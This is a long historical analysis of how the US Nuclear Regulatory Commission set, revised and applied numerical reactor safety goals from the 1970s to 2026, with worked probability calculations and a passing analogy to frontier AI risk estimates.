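The consulting firm Science Applications, Inc. defended the study in a paper comparing the Lewis review with earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the electric utilities. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's average estimate was probably 12 times too high, and at worst less than 4 times too low, but that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. The paper and the Lewis review therefore agreed that the study had overstated its precision, but disagreed about whether anyone could tell if its estimate was too high or too low.

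Operating experience was too limited to confirm the study's estimate. By 1978, the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, this record supports an upper bound on the core-melt rate of about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 200 times lower, and the difference came entirely from modelling. The physicist Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, doubted in a footnote that the method could give high confidence in a probability well below the limit set by experience.

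### Three Mile Island

Lewis and colleagues nevertheless called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They trusted it most for comparing accidents. The study had found that disturbances in normal operation, small coolant leaks and human errors caused much of the risk, and the reviewers complained that the NRC had not adjusted its research or regulation to match.

In January 1979, the NRC accepted the review and said it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable. Hendrie also sent Congress the new instructions to staff. Staff could use the estimates to compare designs but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision, and anyone who quoted the overall results had to indicate how uncertain they were.

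Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the normal flow of water to its steam generators. A relief valve then stuck open, causing a small coolant leak, and the operators, misled by their instruments, mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but the containment building kept in most of the radiation.

The study's ranking of dangers was useful even though its total was unreliable. If the core-melt estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year had been right, the chance of at least one melt in 400 reactor-years would have been about 2%. One accident cannot establish a rate, though, and the core melted only partly. The ranking had identified the kind of accident that happened, and the NRC could have acted on it without choosing a target.

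### The first proposals

Two inquiries into the accident recommended that the NRC explain more clearly what level of safety it wanted. The NRC promised a policy statement on its safety philosophy and "the role of safety-cost tradeoffs" in its decisions.

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, had already recommended numerical goals in May 1979. The committee accepted that engineering judgement would often be the main or only basis for a decision, but thought numbers would provide a yardstick for that judgement. In October 1980 it sent the NRC a trial proposal, which the NRC's history describes in detail.

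The proposal set an upper limit, above which a risk would be unacceptable, and a lower goal. For delayed cancer deaths, the limit was 10 and the goal was fewer than 2 for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, which is slightly more than a large reactor generates in a year. Pollution from a coal plant producing the same electricity would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people, so the limit matched the lowest estimate for coal. The limit and goal for early deaths were five times stricter.

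The committee also gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2. An accident with 1,000 early deaths would count as

1,000^1.2 ≈ 4,000

equivalent deaths, whereas a thousand accidents with one death each would count as 1,000. Plants that met the other criteria would still have to make further improvements if these cost less than $1 million per delayed cancer death averted, or $5 million per equivalent early death.

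The committee set a goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for a large-scale fuel melt because it doubted that anyone could show a much lower frequency with high confidence. Earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures made the analysis too complicated. It therefore added a separate limit on the chance that a melt would lead to a large release of radiation. For example, if melts occurred at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and the containment failed in 1 melt out of 100, the release frequency would be 1 in a million per reactor-year. The designer would have to support two moderate claims instead of a single extreme one, but would still need evidence about how containments behave during a melt.

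The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, also suggested 1 in 10,000 for serious core damage, but did not want the numbers to become licence conditions for individual plants. Chauncey Starr of EPRI, an industry research group, suggested an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 a year for a person's risk of death and a design target of 1 in 100 million. The 10,000-fold gap was a margin for errors in the estimates.

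### What people expected the numbers to do

In April 1981, the NRC invited engineers, academics and representatives of public interest groups to Palo Alto, California, to discuss the proposals. One panel, chaired by a member of the Lewis review, argued that numerical goals would protect the public indirectly, by making regulation "less capricious and more objective". The panel wanted the NRC to use the goals to test whether its ordinary rules were adequate and necessary. It opposed checking each licence application against the goals, because that would only add another layer of analysis to the existing rules.

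A second panel noted that American reactor regulators had used many binding numerical standards but no numerical goals. It supported the attempt to set some, but warned that accident probabilities such as 1 in 10 million are at the limit of what can be known. Both panels' reports appear in the NRC's *Workshop on Frameworks for Developing a Safety Goal* (1981).

The first panel was surprised that proposals based on different and "largely arbitrary" reasoning contained such similar numbers. Solomon and Nelson, of the RAND Corporation, found less agreement when they compared about 90 criteria from the previous ten years. The criteria often differed by orders of magnitude despite equally plausible justifications, and the same number could be justified in quite different ways. None of the criteria dealt adequately with uncertain data.

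Solomon and Nelson still recommended a range for core melts, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. They chose it by grouping the criteria they liked best and discarding outliers, a basis they called "simple and highly subjective". Agreement on a number in the early 1980s was therefore evidence that people would accept it, not that it was the right level of risk.

### The two-year trial

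The NRC published a draft policy in February 1982 and a revised version in 1983, which it adopted for a two-year trial. It issued the final policy in 1986.

| Element | 1982 draft | 1983 trial policy | 1986 final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of early death | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents | Same | Same |
| Risk of cancer death | 0.1% of the risk from other causes, within 50 miles | Same | 0.1%, within 10 miles |
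| Core melt | Under 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Same | No number |
| Value of avoiding radiation | $1,000 per person-rem | Same, mainly for plants that miss an objective | No number |
| Large release of radiation | No number | No number | Under 1 in a million per reactor-year, for staff to study |

During the trial, the numbers had no effect on licensing. Existing regulations remained the only basis for granting a licence, and plant owners did not have to carry out a PRA. The commission also barred the parties in its hearings from litigating the goals, so neither a plant's opponents nor its owner could base an argument on whether it met the core-melt objective.

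NRC staff tested the goals by applying them to a few past decisions on safety rules. According to the NRC's history, the decisions were generally consistent with the goals, but this conclusion depended on how the staff applied the goals, how they treated uncertainty and what other factors they considered. The test is therefore weak evidence that the numbers could guide regulators, since different analysts could have drawn different conclusions from the same goals. Because of the ban on litigation, parties with a stake in a different answer also could not challenge the estimates in a hearing.

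The trial led to some changes. A group of senior staff recommended averaging the cancer risk over people within 10 miles of a plant instead of 50. Few people live right beside a plant, so the larger circle contained many distant residents whose low risk pulled down the average. The advisory committee agreed and also endorsed a principle that no single issue or type of accident should use up more than about 10% of any objective.

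By 1986, the staff no longer wanted the policy to state the two health objectives separately, but the advisory committee insisted that it should. The committee also complained that it could find no proper guidance on how to account for uncertainty in decisions.

### How the Commission derived the two objectives

The final policy begins with two qualitative goals. The first is that a nuclear plant should not add significantly to any individual's risk to life and health. The second is that the plant's risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. The commissioners used the two numerical levels, known as the quantitative health objectives, to judge whether plants achieve these goals.

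The first objective covers people who die soon after an accident from a very high dose of radiation. For an average person living within a mile of the plant boundary, this risk should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents, such as car crashes and falls. In the United States, that background risk was about 5 in 10,000 a year:

0.001 × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year

The second objective covers deaths from cancer among people within 10 miles. The risk from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes, which was about 2 in 1,000 a year:

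0.001 × 2 in 1,000 = 2 in a million a year

The commissioners chose 0.1% because they expected that, at that level of risk, people near a plant would have no special concern about it. They added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. The objectives therefore do not mark a boundary between safe and unsafe plants.

Nobody could check either objective by counting deaths. Suppose a large release of radiation would kill 1 in 20 of the people within a mile. The first objective would then allow one such release per 100,000 reactor-years. By the rule of three, operators could support a claim that they meet this limit only after 300,000 reactor-years without a release. That would take 100 reactors 3,000 years.

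The 1975 study had estimated the risk of early death at 1 in 5 billion a year, which is 2,500 times lower than the first objective. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the study averaged over about 15 million people living near reactors, and those within a mile face a higher risk. But the comparison shows that a rough estimate can still be informative if it is far below the target, because even a large error may not change the conclusion. It is difficult to show that the error isn't larger still, and the Lewis reviewers had been unable to say how wrong the study might be.

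### How the policy dealt with uncertainty

The commissioners described the objectives as "aiming points" because the methods were uncertain and the data had gaps. A plant that met both objectives still had to comply with every existing regulation, and the goals could not be the sole basis for a licensing decision. Staff could use the goals to judge whether the regulations were adequate.

This arrangement greatly reduced the harm that a wrong estimate could do. If analysts underestimated a plant's risk, the plant would still have its containment building, backup cooling and emergency plans, because other regulations required them. The arrangement also gave the estimates less influence. A company has little reason to manipulate an estimate that cannot get it a licence, but it also has little reason to make a plant safer to improve that estimate.

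The commission chose the mean estimate for comparisons with the objectives, but the mean covers only the possibilities in the model. The commission therefore also asked for sensitivity studies, in which analysts change one assumption at a time to see how much the result changes. Suppose an estimate rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million when analysts assume a weaker containment. The regulator then knows that whether the plant meets the first objective depends on the containment assumption, and can pay for research on it or require a stronger building. The commission also wanted the estimates to be supported by engineering arguments that do not depend on probabilities.

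The goals excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. The commissioners said there was no basis for measuring these risks and promised to do everything necessary to keep them very low. A plant can therefore meet both objectives even if its total risk, including sabotage, exceeds them. This may matter little for reactors if attacks are rare and guards are effective. For frontier AI, an equivalent exclusion would leave out deliberate misuse, the subject of most of the numerical risk estimates researchers have produced so far.

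The commissioners also defended the use of numbers by arguing that quantification exposes uncertainty rather than causing it, a point the NRC repeated in 1995. They added that quantification may even help to reduce uncertainty. A regulator who relies on engineering judgement knows just as little about how a molten core behaves, but the decision doesn't show this.

The history of the Reactor Safety Study partly supports this argument. Because Rasmussen's team had written down a model, reviewers could identify its weak treatment of common causes, and Science Applications, Inc. could express its disagreement as factors of 12 and 13. However, Lewis and colleagues found the calculations very hard to follow, and thought the summary, which the public and policymakers read most widely, did not emphasize the uncertainties enough. Specialists who spent a year on the numbers could see the uncertainty,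 but the press release simply gave readers' risk as 1 in 5 billion.

### What the Commission dropped

Both earlier versions included the core-melt objective. The commission had originally proposed it because estimates of an accident's consequences were especially uncertain, and the frequency of a melt was easier to calculate. In 1985, the advisory committee asked for more attention to it. The final policy contains no numerical core-melt objective, and the commission instead aimed for reasonable assurance that no American plant would suffer severe core damage.

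This sounds much stricter than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. With about 100 reactors, the old objective would allow an average of one core melt every 100 years. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one would be

1 − e^(−100 × 40 ÷ 10,000) = 1 − e^(−0.4) ≈ 33%

Anyone could do this calculation with the 1983 policy and ask whether a one-in-three chance was acceptable. The 1986 wording gives no comparable figure to argue about. Staff guidance later brought back the 1983 number as a surrogate measure.

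The commission also removed the figure of $1,000 per person-rem. A person-rem is a unit of collective radiation dose, such as 1 rem to one person or a tenth of a rem to each of ten people. Under the 1982 draft, a $2 million improvement would have been worth making if it was expected to prevent more than 2,000 person-rem. The 1983 version restricted such comparisons mainly to plants that missed an objective, so an owner who met them all could stop making improvements.

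While the NRC's figure of $1,000 per person-rem was in the drafts, it revealed a tenfold disagreement over how much a plant owner should spend to prevent a death. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, proposed $100 per person-rem, which it considered equivalent to $1 million per life saved. By the same conversion, the NRC's figure came to $10 million per life. The advisory committee worried instead that cost-benefit calculations would come to dominate decisions that should rest on judgement.

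NRC staff kept using $1,000 per person-rem in their analyses, but the policy no longer committed the commission to that figure. After Three Mile Island, the NRC had promised to explain the role of safety-cost tradeoffs. The two remaining objectives compare the risk from a plant with other risks of death, and do not show how much the commission would have owners spend to reduce it further. Drafting a numerical policy made the tradeoff public for four years, but the commission still left it out of the final version.

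In the policy, the commission also asked its staff to examine a guideline that a large release of radiation should occur less than once in a million reactor-years. The advisory committee had suggested such a guideline in April 1986. The staff could not develop a version without making it significantly stricter than the health objectives, and the commission ended the work in 1993 (NRC 1998). In the example above, where a release kills 1 in 20 people within a mile, the guideline would be ten times as strict as the first objective.

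### The separate views of Asselstine and Bernthal

Two commissioners, James Asselstine and Frederick Bernthal, supported the policy but published separate views. Asselstine wanted a criterion that containment buildings fail in no more than 1 in 100 severe core damage accidents. The Chernobyl disaster had happened four months earlier, and the American industry was stressing that its reactors had strong containments. Asselstine thought that, if so, the industry and the commission should be willing to commit to a level of containment performance.

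Opponents of the criterion argued that the behavior of a melting core and the containment around it was too complex and uncertain. Asselstine called this inconsistent, because analysts had to study the same behavior to compare a plant with the health objectives. They also had to study it for the cost-benefit analyses that the NRC's rules required before it could order changes to existing plants.

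The way risk is calculated supports Asselstine's argument. To estimate the risk of early death, an analyst multiplies the frequency of core damage by the chance that the containment fails, and then by the chance that the release kills a person nearby. If the chance of containment failure is too uncertain to have a target, the risk of early death is at least as hard to estimate. A defender of the policy could reply that the health objectives leave designers free to choose between preventing accidents and containing them. Asselstine knew of this objection but thought that the containment, as the last barrier, needed its own standard because nobody could rule out a core melt.

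Asselstine also criticized the commission for postponing a decision on how to weigh costs against benefits. He believed that, when choosing the goals, the commissioners had taken into account the level of safety that most existing plants already appeared to have achieved, and he wanted a stricter goal for new designs. If he was right about how the goals were chosen, they reflected current practice more than they guided it.

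Bernthal objected that the 0.1% was arbitrary and that the objectives took no explicit account of how many people live near a plant. A reactor in New York's Central Park could meet them. Both objectives limit the average risk per person, so the permitted number of deaths grows with the population. If one plant has 100 people within a mile and 50,000 within 10 miles, a city plant with 100,000 and 5 million would be permitted 1,000 times as many deaths under the one-mile objective and 100 times as many under the 10-mile objective.

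| Plant | Early deaths allowed per year | Cancer deaths allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Rural | 0.00005 | 0.1 |
| City | 0.05 | 10 |

Each person near the two plants faces the same permitted risk, but the city plant could cause 100 times as many cancer deaths and 1,000 times as many early deaths. The advisory committee made a similar point in 1985 when it described the cancer objective as a limit on individual risk rather than on risk to society. The qualitative goal refers to society, but neither numerical objective measures total harm.

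Bernthal would have set goals for the whole country. Severe core damage should happen no more than once in 100 years on average, and accidents with substantial damage outside the plant no more than once in 1,000 years. Bernthal also wanted at least 90% confidence that the second goal was met, while the commission accepted a mean estimate. With 100 reactors, these goals correspond to 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and if the number of reactors doubled, the allowed rates for each reactor would halve.

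Experience could provide evidence that the industry was missing a national goal of this kind much sooner than it could confirm that the industry was meeting it. If the industry had exactly met the goal of one core damage accident per century, the chance of two or more within 20 years would have been under 2%. Two accidents in that time would therefore have been strong evidence that the industry was missing the goal, regardless of the PRA estimates.

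## How the US reactor goals were used after 1986

After 1986, the NRC used its safety goals mainly to decide how much additional safety to demand from plants that already met its regulations. Staff seldom worked with the two health objectives directly, because estimating deaths near a plant requires modelling everything from the first pump failure to the weather on the day of the accident. They relied instead on surrogate measures, chiefly a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The NRC could reject a proposed safety requirement on the basis of these numbers, and a plant's owner could use them to help get permission for a change, but a plant did not lose its licence for missing them.

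### Four levels of goals

In May 1987, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards proposed arranging the goals in levels, each easier to assess than the one above it. NRC staff adopted the idea in 1989, and the NRC's history of the goals describes the resulting levels.

| Level | Goal | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No significant added risk to individuals or society | None |
| 2 | The two health objectives | About 5 in 10 million a year for early death, 2 in a million for cancer death |
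| 3 | Large release of radiation | 1 in a million per reactor-year |
| 4 | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |

At the fourth level, the committee also wanted containments to prevent a large release in at least nine out of ten core melts, and it wanted a measure of how well a plant's staff run it. It considered this measure essential because the available methods mostly analysed a plant's design. The commissioners agreed that good operation was vital but did not think anyone could quantify it like the other objectives. They told their own staff to treat it as a major uncertainty.

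The committee later advised that a lower level should be consistent with the level above and not so strict that it amounted to a new policy. The core damage figure does not fit this advice well. In a 1996 letter attached to a staff paper by Callan (1998), in *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*, the committee acknowledged that the health objectives alone could allow a core damage frequency above 1 in 1,000. Suppose that the containment fails early in 1 core melt out of 100, and that such a failure kills 1 in 20 of the people within a mile. Each core melt then gives a nearby resident a 1 in 2,000 chance of early death, and the first health objective permits

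5 in 10 million × 2,000 = 1 in 1,000 core melts per reactor-year

The surrogate, core damage frequency, is ten times as strict as the two health objectives require, so a plant could miss it while meeting both. The committee still wanted to keep it and make it a fundamental goal alongside the health objectives, which made it partly a target in its own right.

Some plants did miss it. In 1988 the NRC asked every owner to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most did so with a PRA, though the studies varied in quality. By 1997 several operating plants had estimates above 1 in 10,000, according to a memo by the NRC's chairman that Callan also attached. The chairman gave this as an argument against making the figure a fundamental goal.

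An annual figure can also hide short periods of high risk, such as when a reactor is shut down with its coolant partly drained. The committee asked for guidance on cases such as a frequency of 1 in 100 per reactor-year that lasts for one day. That day contributes 0.01 ÷ 365, or about 1 in 37,000, which is more than a quarter of the annual allowance.

In June 1990 the commissioners decided not to make any of these numbers a licensing requirement. A sample of PRAs suggested that plants did better than the health objectives required, but the commissioners considered the results too uncertain to use as a legal standard. They called the core damage figure "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging the regulations on accident prevention. They also declined to require 1 in 100,000 for new designs, although the utilities' research institute and General Electric had chosen that figure for themselves.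 The institute described it as a goal for protecting the owner's investment, since a core melt can destroy a plant without hurting anyone outside it.

### The attempt to define a large release

The third level failed because nobody could find a workable definition of a large release. In 1989, staff proposed counting any release that could cause an early death outside the plant. The commissioners wanted a definition based on the release itself, not on who lived nearby. Staff then tried to find the amount of radioactive material that could kill at least one person at a representative site.

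In 1990, the commissioners had believed that the guideline of 1 in a million was stricter than the health objectives by no more than a factor of ten. Staff reported in 1993 that it was stricter by several orders of magnitude, whichever definition they used. The arithmetic shows how this can happen. A release once in a million reactor-years produces a risk equal to the first health objective only if it kills half of the people within a mile:

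1 in a million × 0.5 = 5 in 10 million

If 1,000 people live within a mile, a release just large enough to kill one person gives each of them an average risk of 1 in a billion a year, 500 times lower than the objective. The advisory committee concluded that a definition of a large release would either replace the existing goals or, if it agreed with them, add nothing. The commissioners ended work on the definition in June 1993. They had published a numerical target before anyone knew which releases it covered, and it took them seven years to learn how strict it was.

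Large early release frequency took its place. The utilities' research institute introduced the term in 1995, and NRC staff adopted it two years later. It measures how often a plant is expected to have a large release before people nearby can evacuate, which could therefore cause early deaths. The staff's guideline was 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, which they derived from existing PRAs as the value that would ensure a plant met the first health objective without being unduly strict. The guideline matches the objective if an early release kills, on average, 1 in 20 of the people within a mile. Large early release frequency has a much clearer link to the health objective than core damage frequency does, although the link is only as good as the PRAs behind it. It omits releases that come late enough for people to leave, even those that make the land uninhabitable.

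### A point at which to stop regulating

In the same 1990 memorandum, the commissioners said that the goals defined "how safe is safe enough" and should guide staff on how far to go when proposing improvements. Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, explained how the goals work with the backfit rule, which governs changes that the NRC orders at existing plants. The NRC must order any change that a plant needs for "adequate protection" of the public, a legal minimum with no numerical definition. Beyond that minimum, it may order a change that substantially improves safety and is worth its cost. The safety goals help staff locate the point at which further improvements can no longer pass these tests.

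Members of the advisory committee argued about this in December 2000, in a meeting transcribed in the NRC's *478th Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2000). Joseph Murphy, who had worked on the goals for years, said they showed the staff "when to stop regulating". Graham Wallis found this very strange, because players in a game try to score a goal and don't stop at the goal line. The chairman, Dana Powers, replied that without a stopping point, regulators would keep demanding small improvements at tremendous cost.

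Another member, Thomas Kress, also wanted an upper limit. Kress described a plant that follows every regulation and passes its inspections but has a core damage frequency of 5 in 1,000, and thought this figure should count as evidence of inadequate protection. Murphy agreed that the NRC would eventually need such a limit, but said the commissioners wanted more experience with PRA first. Murphy also gave a case in which a good number would not be enough. If the owner of an extremely safe plant expelled the NRC's resident inspectors, the NRC would have to get them back or shut the plant down, whatever the PRA showed.

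Mario Bonaca saw a problem with using PRAs to judge the regulations. Existing plants have more safety margin than the rules demand, and nobody had analysed one that only just complied. A low risk estimate may therefore reflect the extra margin rather than the regulations. Murphy joked that such a plant could never start up, and so would have a core damage frequency of zero, because it would lack so many things that the NRC doesn't regulate.

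The staff tried to put the 1990 guidance into the policy statement. The revised text in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) stated that the goals were not limits. The commissioners did not issue it, and the statement has not changed since 1986.

### Screening safety upgrades

When NRC staff propose a new requirement for existing reactors, they first ask whether plants need it for adequate protection or to comply with existing rules. If so, the safety goals are not grounds for rejecting it. Otherwise the proposal must provide a substantial increase in safety, which staff usually judge with a safety goal screening. They estimate how much the requirement would lower the average core damage frequency of the affected plants and how likely the containment is to fail early if the core is damaged. They compare costs with benefits only after this screening.

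According to the NRC's guidelines, reducing the frequency of core damage by at least 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year is clearly substantial. A new pump that lowered the frequency from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 would easily meet that mark. At a plant that starts at 5 in 100,000, even eliminating the risk of core damage would fall short. A smaller reduction may still pass, especially if the chance of early containment failure is above 1 in 10, and managers can consider qualitative arguments. The commissioners deliberately set no numerical threshold for "substantial".

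The screening is good evidence that the goals guided regulators, because staff must calculate a number derived from the goals for each proposal. But a cheap improvement with a modest benefit can fail the screening before anyone considers its cost, as happened in the decision about spent fuel described below.

### Judging changes that plants request

Owners also ask the NRC for permission to change their plants, for example to keep a backup pump out of service longer during repairs. In its 1995 policy on PRA, the NRC still ruled out using the safety goals to grant individual plants relief from requirements. In 1998, it issued Regulatory Guide 1.174, which uses the surrogates to judge such requests. At a 1999 workshop, a representative of the consumer group Public Citizen feared that revised goals would be used to relax regulation, and doubted that the PRAs were valid.

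An owner first calculates how much the change would raise core damage frequency. The third revision of the NRC's guide then sorts requests as follows.

| Increase in core damage frequency per reactor-year | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | The NRC considers it, usually without an estimate of the plant's total |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | The NRC considers it only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 |
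| More than 1 in 100,000 | The NRC does not normally consider it |

The owner repeats the comparison for large early releases, with every number ten times lower. Even if the plant passes both comparisons, it must also keep enough safety margin and several independent layers of protection, and it may not rely too heavily on staff procedures in place of equipment.

Suppose a plant has an estimated core damage frequency of 4 in 100,000, and the longer pump repairs would add 3 in a million. The request falls in the middle row, and the total of 4.3 in 100,000 is low enough to qualify. But if the analysis left out fires that contribute another 7 in 100,000, the true total is about 1.1 in 10,000 and the request should not have qualified. The guide requires owners to show that anything they omit would not affect the decision. It also states that nobody can yet calculate how a badly run organisation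 affects a plant's risk.

The NRC describes the lines between the rows as "intentionally blurry". Reviewers examine a request more closely as its estimate approaches a line, and an owner slightly over it can argue that the calculation was pessimistic. This is sensible, since a PRA cannot distinguish an increase of 0.9 in a million from one of 1.1 in a million. But when owners use a process that lets them approve their own changes, the lines become firm, and an owner whose estimate exceeds the guideline must go back to the NRC. The regulator can treat a number as approximate while it makes the final judgement itself, but it needs a fixed line when it lets the company make that judgement.

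The guide also gives owners a reason to want low estimates, which the 1986 policy largely did not. An owner could split one large change into several small ones, each below 1 in a million, so the guide calls for tracking the cumulative effect. The NRC relies on outside reviews and technical standards to guard against biased PRAs, and it asks for a better PRA when a request depends more heavily on it.

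### The decision on spent fuel

Used fuel stays hot and radioactive for years after it leaves a reactor, so operators keep it under water in pools. American pools often hold four times as much as their designers planned, because the government never opened the permanent repository it promised. If a pool lost its water, the fuel could catch fire. The pools at Fukushima did not fail in 2011, but the accident revived an old proposal to move older fuel into dry casks, which need no water.

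NRC staff analysed a requirement to move all fuel more than five years old by 2019. For one group of 31 pools, which sit high above the ground at older boiling-water reactors, they estimated the frequency of a release like this:

| Cause | Events per million years | Chance that the pool leaks | Chance that air cannot cool the fuel | Releases per million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe earthquake | 16.5 | 10% | 8% | 0.13 |
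| Extreme earthquake | 4.9 | 100% | 100% | 4.9 |
| Other causes, such as a dropped cask | | | | 0.44 |
| Total | | | | 5.5 |

These figures come from the NRC's *Correction Notice* (2013). The extreme earthquake accounts for nearly 90% of the total, and staff assumed that in this case the pool would leak and the fuel would overheat. With other assumptions, the total ranged from 1.1 to 30 per million years.

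The proposal failed the safety goal screening by a wide margin. Staff expected no early deaths within a mile. They estimated the risk of a fatal cancer for someone living near a plant at 1.52 in 100 million a year, and their updated objective was 1.84 in a million. Three significant digits are far too many for an estimate whose inputs vary 27-fold. But the objective was about 120 times higher than the estimate, so a 27-fold error would not have changed the result. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards endorsed the conclusion in its letter, *Staff Evaluation and Recommendation for Japan Lessons-Learned Tier 3 Issue* (2013), and considered many of the assumptions too pessimistic. For example, staff had assumed that emergency water supplies would fail at full pools but work 95% of the time at emptier ones.

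The comparison of costs and benefits was less certain. For each of the 31 pools, moving the fuel would cost about $52 million and bring benefits worth $7 million. The staff's high estimates raised the benefits to $73 million, more than the cost, and reversed the result for every other group of pools too. The NRC's main analysis valued the health benefits within 50 miles at $1.6 million per pool. Including people farther away and doubling the value of avoided radiation also raised this figure, to about $21 million.

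NRC chairman Allison Macfarlane objected in *Chairman Macfarlane's Comments on COMSECY-13-0030* that the health objectives left out the main harm. According to the NRC staff's study of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, a fire in a full spent fuel pool could make 9,400 square miles uninhabitable and displace 4 million people for a long time. With less fuel in the pool, both figures would be about one-fiftieth as large, and the economic damage would be about $100 billion lower.

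These consequences barely affect the health objectives, because the study assumed that people would leave contaminated land and return only when radiation had fallen far enough. Moving them away keeps the number of cancers low, which is part of the reason an accident that displaces millions can still meet the cancer objective.

The cost-benefit analysis included lost property, but it multiplied the loss by the frequency of a fire. At 5.5 fires per million years in each pool, saving $100 billion per fire is worth about $550,000 a year per pool. Across all 31 pools, the same frequency gives about a 1 in 300 chance of at least one fire in 20 years. Commissioners could reasonably accept that chance, but the safety goals include no figure to compare it with.

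Macfarlane also criticized the staff for concentrating on earthquakes. Nobody can calculate the probability of an attack on a pool, so Macfarlane wanted protection that would help no matter what drained the water. One cheap option was to surround each hot fuel bundle with eight cooler ones instead of four. In one of the staff's calculations, this arrangement prevented any release for at least three days, whereas fuel in the usual pattern caught fire after 40 hours. Staff had not analysed the option in detail because the commission had told them not to spend time on cheaper measures that were unlikely to bring a substantial improvement. Macfarlane agreed to drop the five-year plan, which might have been physically impossible, but wanted staff to study alternatives like this one.

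The other four commissioners voted to end the work. In a vote published with Macfarlane's, William Magwood conceded that a pool fire could have more widespread effects than the accidents the NRC's methods were designed for, and that this made some of the cost-benefit analysis questionable. He still thought the safety goal screening was enough to support the decision. William Ostendorff had earlier defended using the health objectives as a way to keep regulation predictable, as ExchangeMonitor's *RadWaste Vol. 7 No. 1* reported. *Staff Requirements* (Bavol, 2014) recorded on 23 May that there would be no more general studies of mandatory faster transfer, and that staff were to tell plant owners about the benefits of the eight-bundle pattern, which remained voluntary.

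The decision relied heavily on the numbers, which made its basis clear enough for Macfarlane to show what it left out. But the commissioners already knew about this omission. In 1997, staff had pointed out that Chernobyl showed how much harm contaminated land could do, and that no goal covered it. In 2000, the staff advised against a numerical goal for land contamination because the models were too weak, and proposed a general statement about the environment instead. After Fukushima, the commissioners chose to update their cost-benefit guidance and declined to explore a separate policy on property damage. They held that economic losses should not have the same regulatory status as the protection of health.

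Leaving land out of the goals is defensible if land is only property, since owners can insure it and governments can compensate them for losing it, but it is harder to defend when millions of people lose their homes. Uncertainty is also a weak reason to leave land out, because the commissioners adopted the health objectives despite large uncertainties in the same accident models.

### What the accident record can show

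American power reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If they had exactly met the core damage target of 1 in 10,000 throughout, the expected number of accidents would be 0.5, and the chance of at least one would be

1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%

The only core damage accident at a large US commercial reactor was at Three Mile Island in 1979. The table shows how well a record of one accident fits other possible accident rates.

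| True rate per reactor-year | Expected accidents | Chance of at least one | Chance of no more than one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 | 99% | 4% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2.5 | 92% | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 | 39% | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 | 5% | 99.9% |

The record is strong evidence against an average rate as high as 1 in 1,000, and about equally strong evidence against one as low as 1 in 100,000. It fits the target well but also fits a rate five times higher. To confirm the target with 95% confidence after one accident, the industry would need a total of about 47,000 reactor-years without a second, which would take more than 400 further years at its present size. Three accidents in 5,000 reactor-years would have been strong evidence against the target, because the chance of that many is only about 1.4% if the target is met.

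With so few accidents, the observed rate depends heavily on which events are counted. Some of the fuel melted in 1966 at Fermi 1, a small demonstration reactor near Detroit with an unusual design, and counting it doubles the rate to 1 in 2,500. The average also covers reactors that changed over time. Owners retrained operators and altered equipment after Three Mile Island, and the roughly 4,600 reactor-years since then have passed without core damage. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,500 for this later period, which is slightly too low because the count starts just after an accident.

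Worldwide data cover more operating experience, about 20,000 reactor-years. Besides Three Mile Island, cores melted at Chernobyl in 1986 and in three reactors at Fukushima in 2011. The three accidents amount to about one per 6,700 reactor-years, and the five damaged reactors to one per 4,000. The choice of count affects the conclusion, because at the target rate there would be a 32% chance of three or more accidents but a 5% chance of five or more independent core melts. The three melts at Fukushima were not independent, since one tsunami caused them all. But the target applies to each reactor, and a PRA that treats neighbouring reactors separately can miss an event that damages several at once.

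Whether foreign accidents belong in an estimate for American plants is also debatable. Chernobyl's reactor had a Soviet design that no American utility used, and it lacked a Western-style containment building. Fukushima is harder to exclude because its reactors were an American design still in service in the United States. But almost any accident looks like a special case once investigators have explained it. A defender of American plants could, for example, call Fukushima's sea wall, which was too low for the tsunami, a local mistake. An analyst who excludes every accident on such grounds will always get a reassuring rate.

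The operating record provides much weaker evidence about the other surrogate, the frequency of large early releases. American plants have run for 5,000 reactor-years without one, so the upper bound on the frequency is 3 ÷ 5,000, or about 1 in 1,700 reactor-years. That is 60 times the guideline of 1 in 100,000.

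## The dispute over making the reactor health objectives binding, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, NRC staff wanted to make the two 1986 health objectives, which had been goals, legally binding in a new licensing rule called Part 53. The commissioners rejected the idea in 2024. Under the final rule, which took effect in April 2026, a company proposes its own risk target and must show by calculation that its reactor design meets it.

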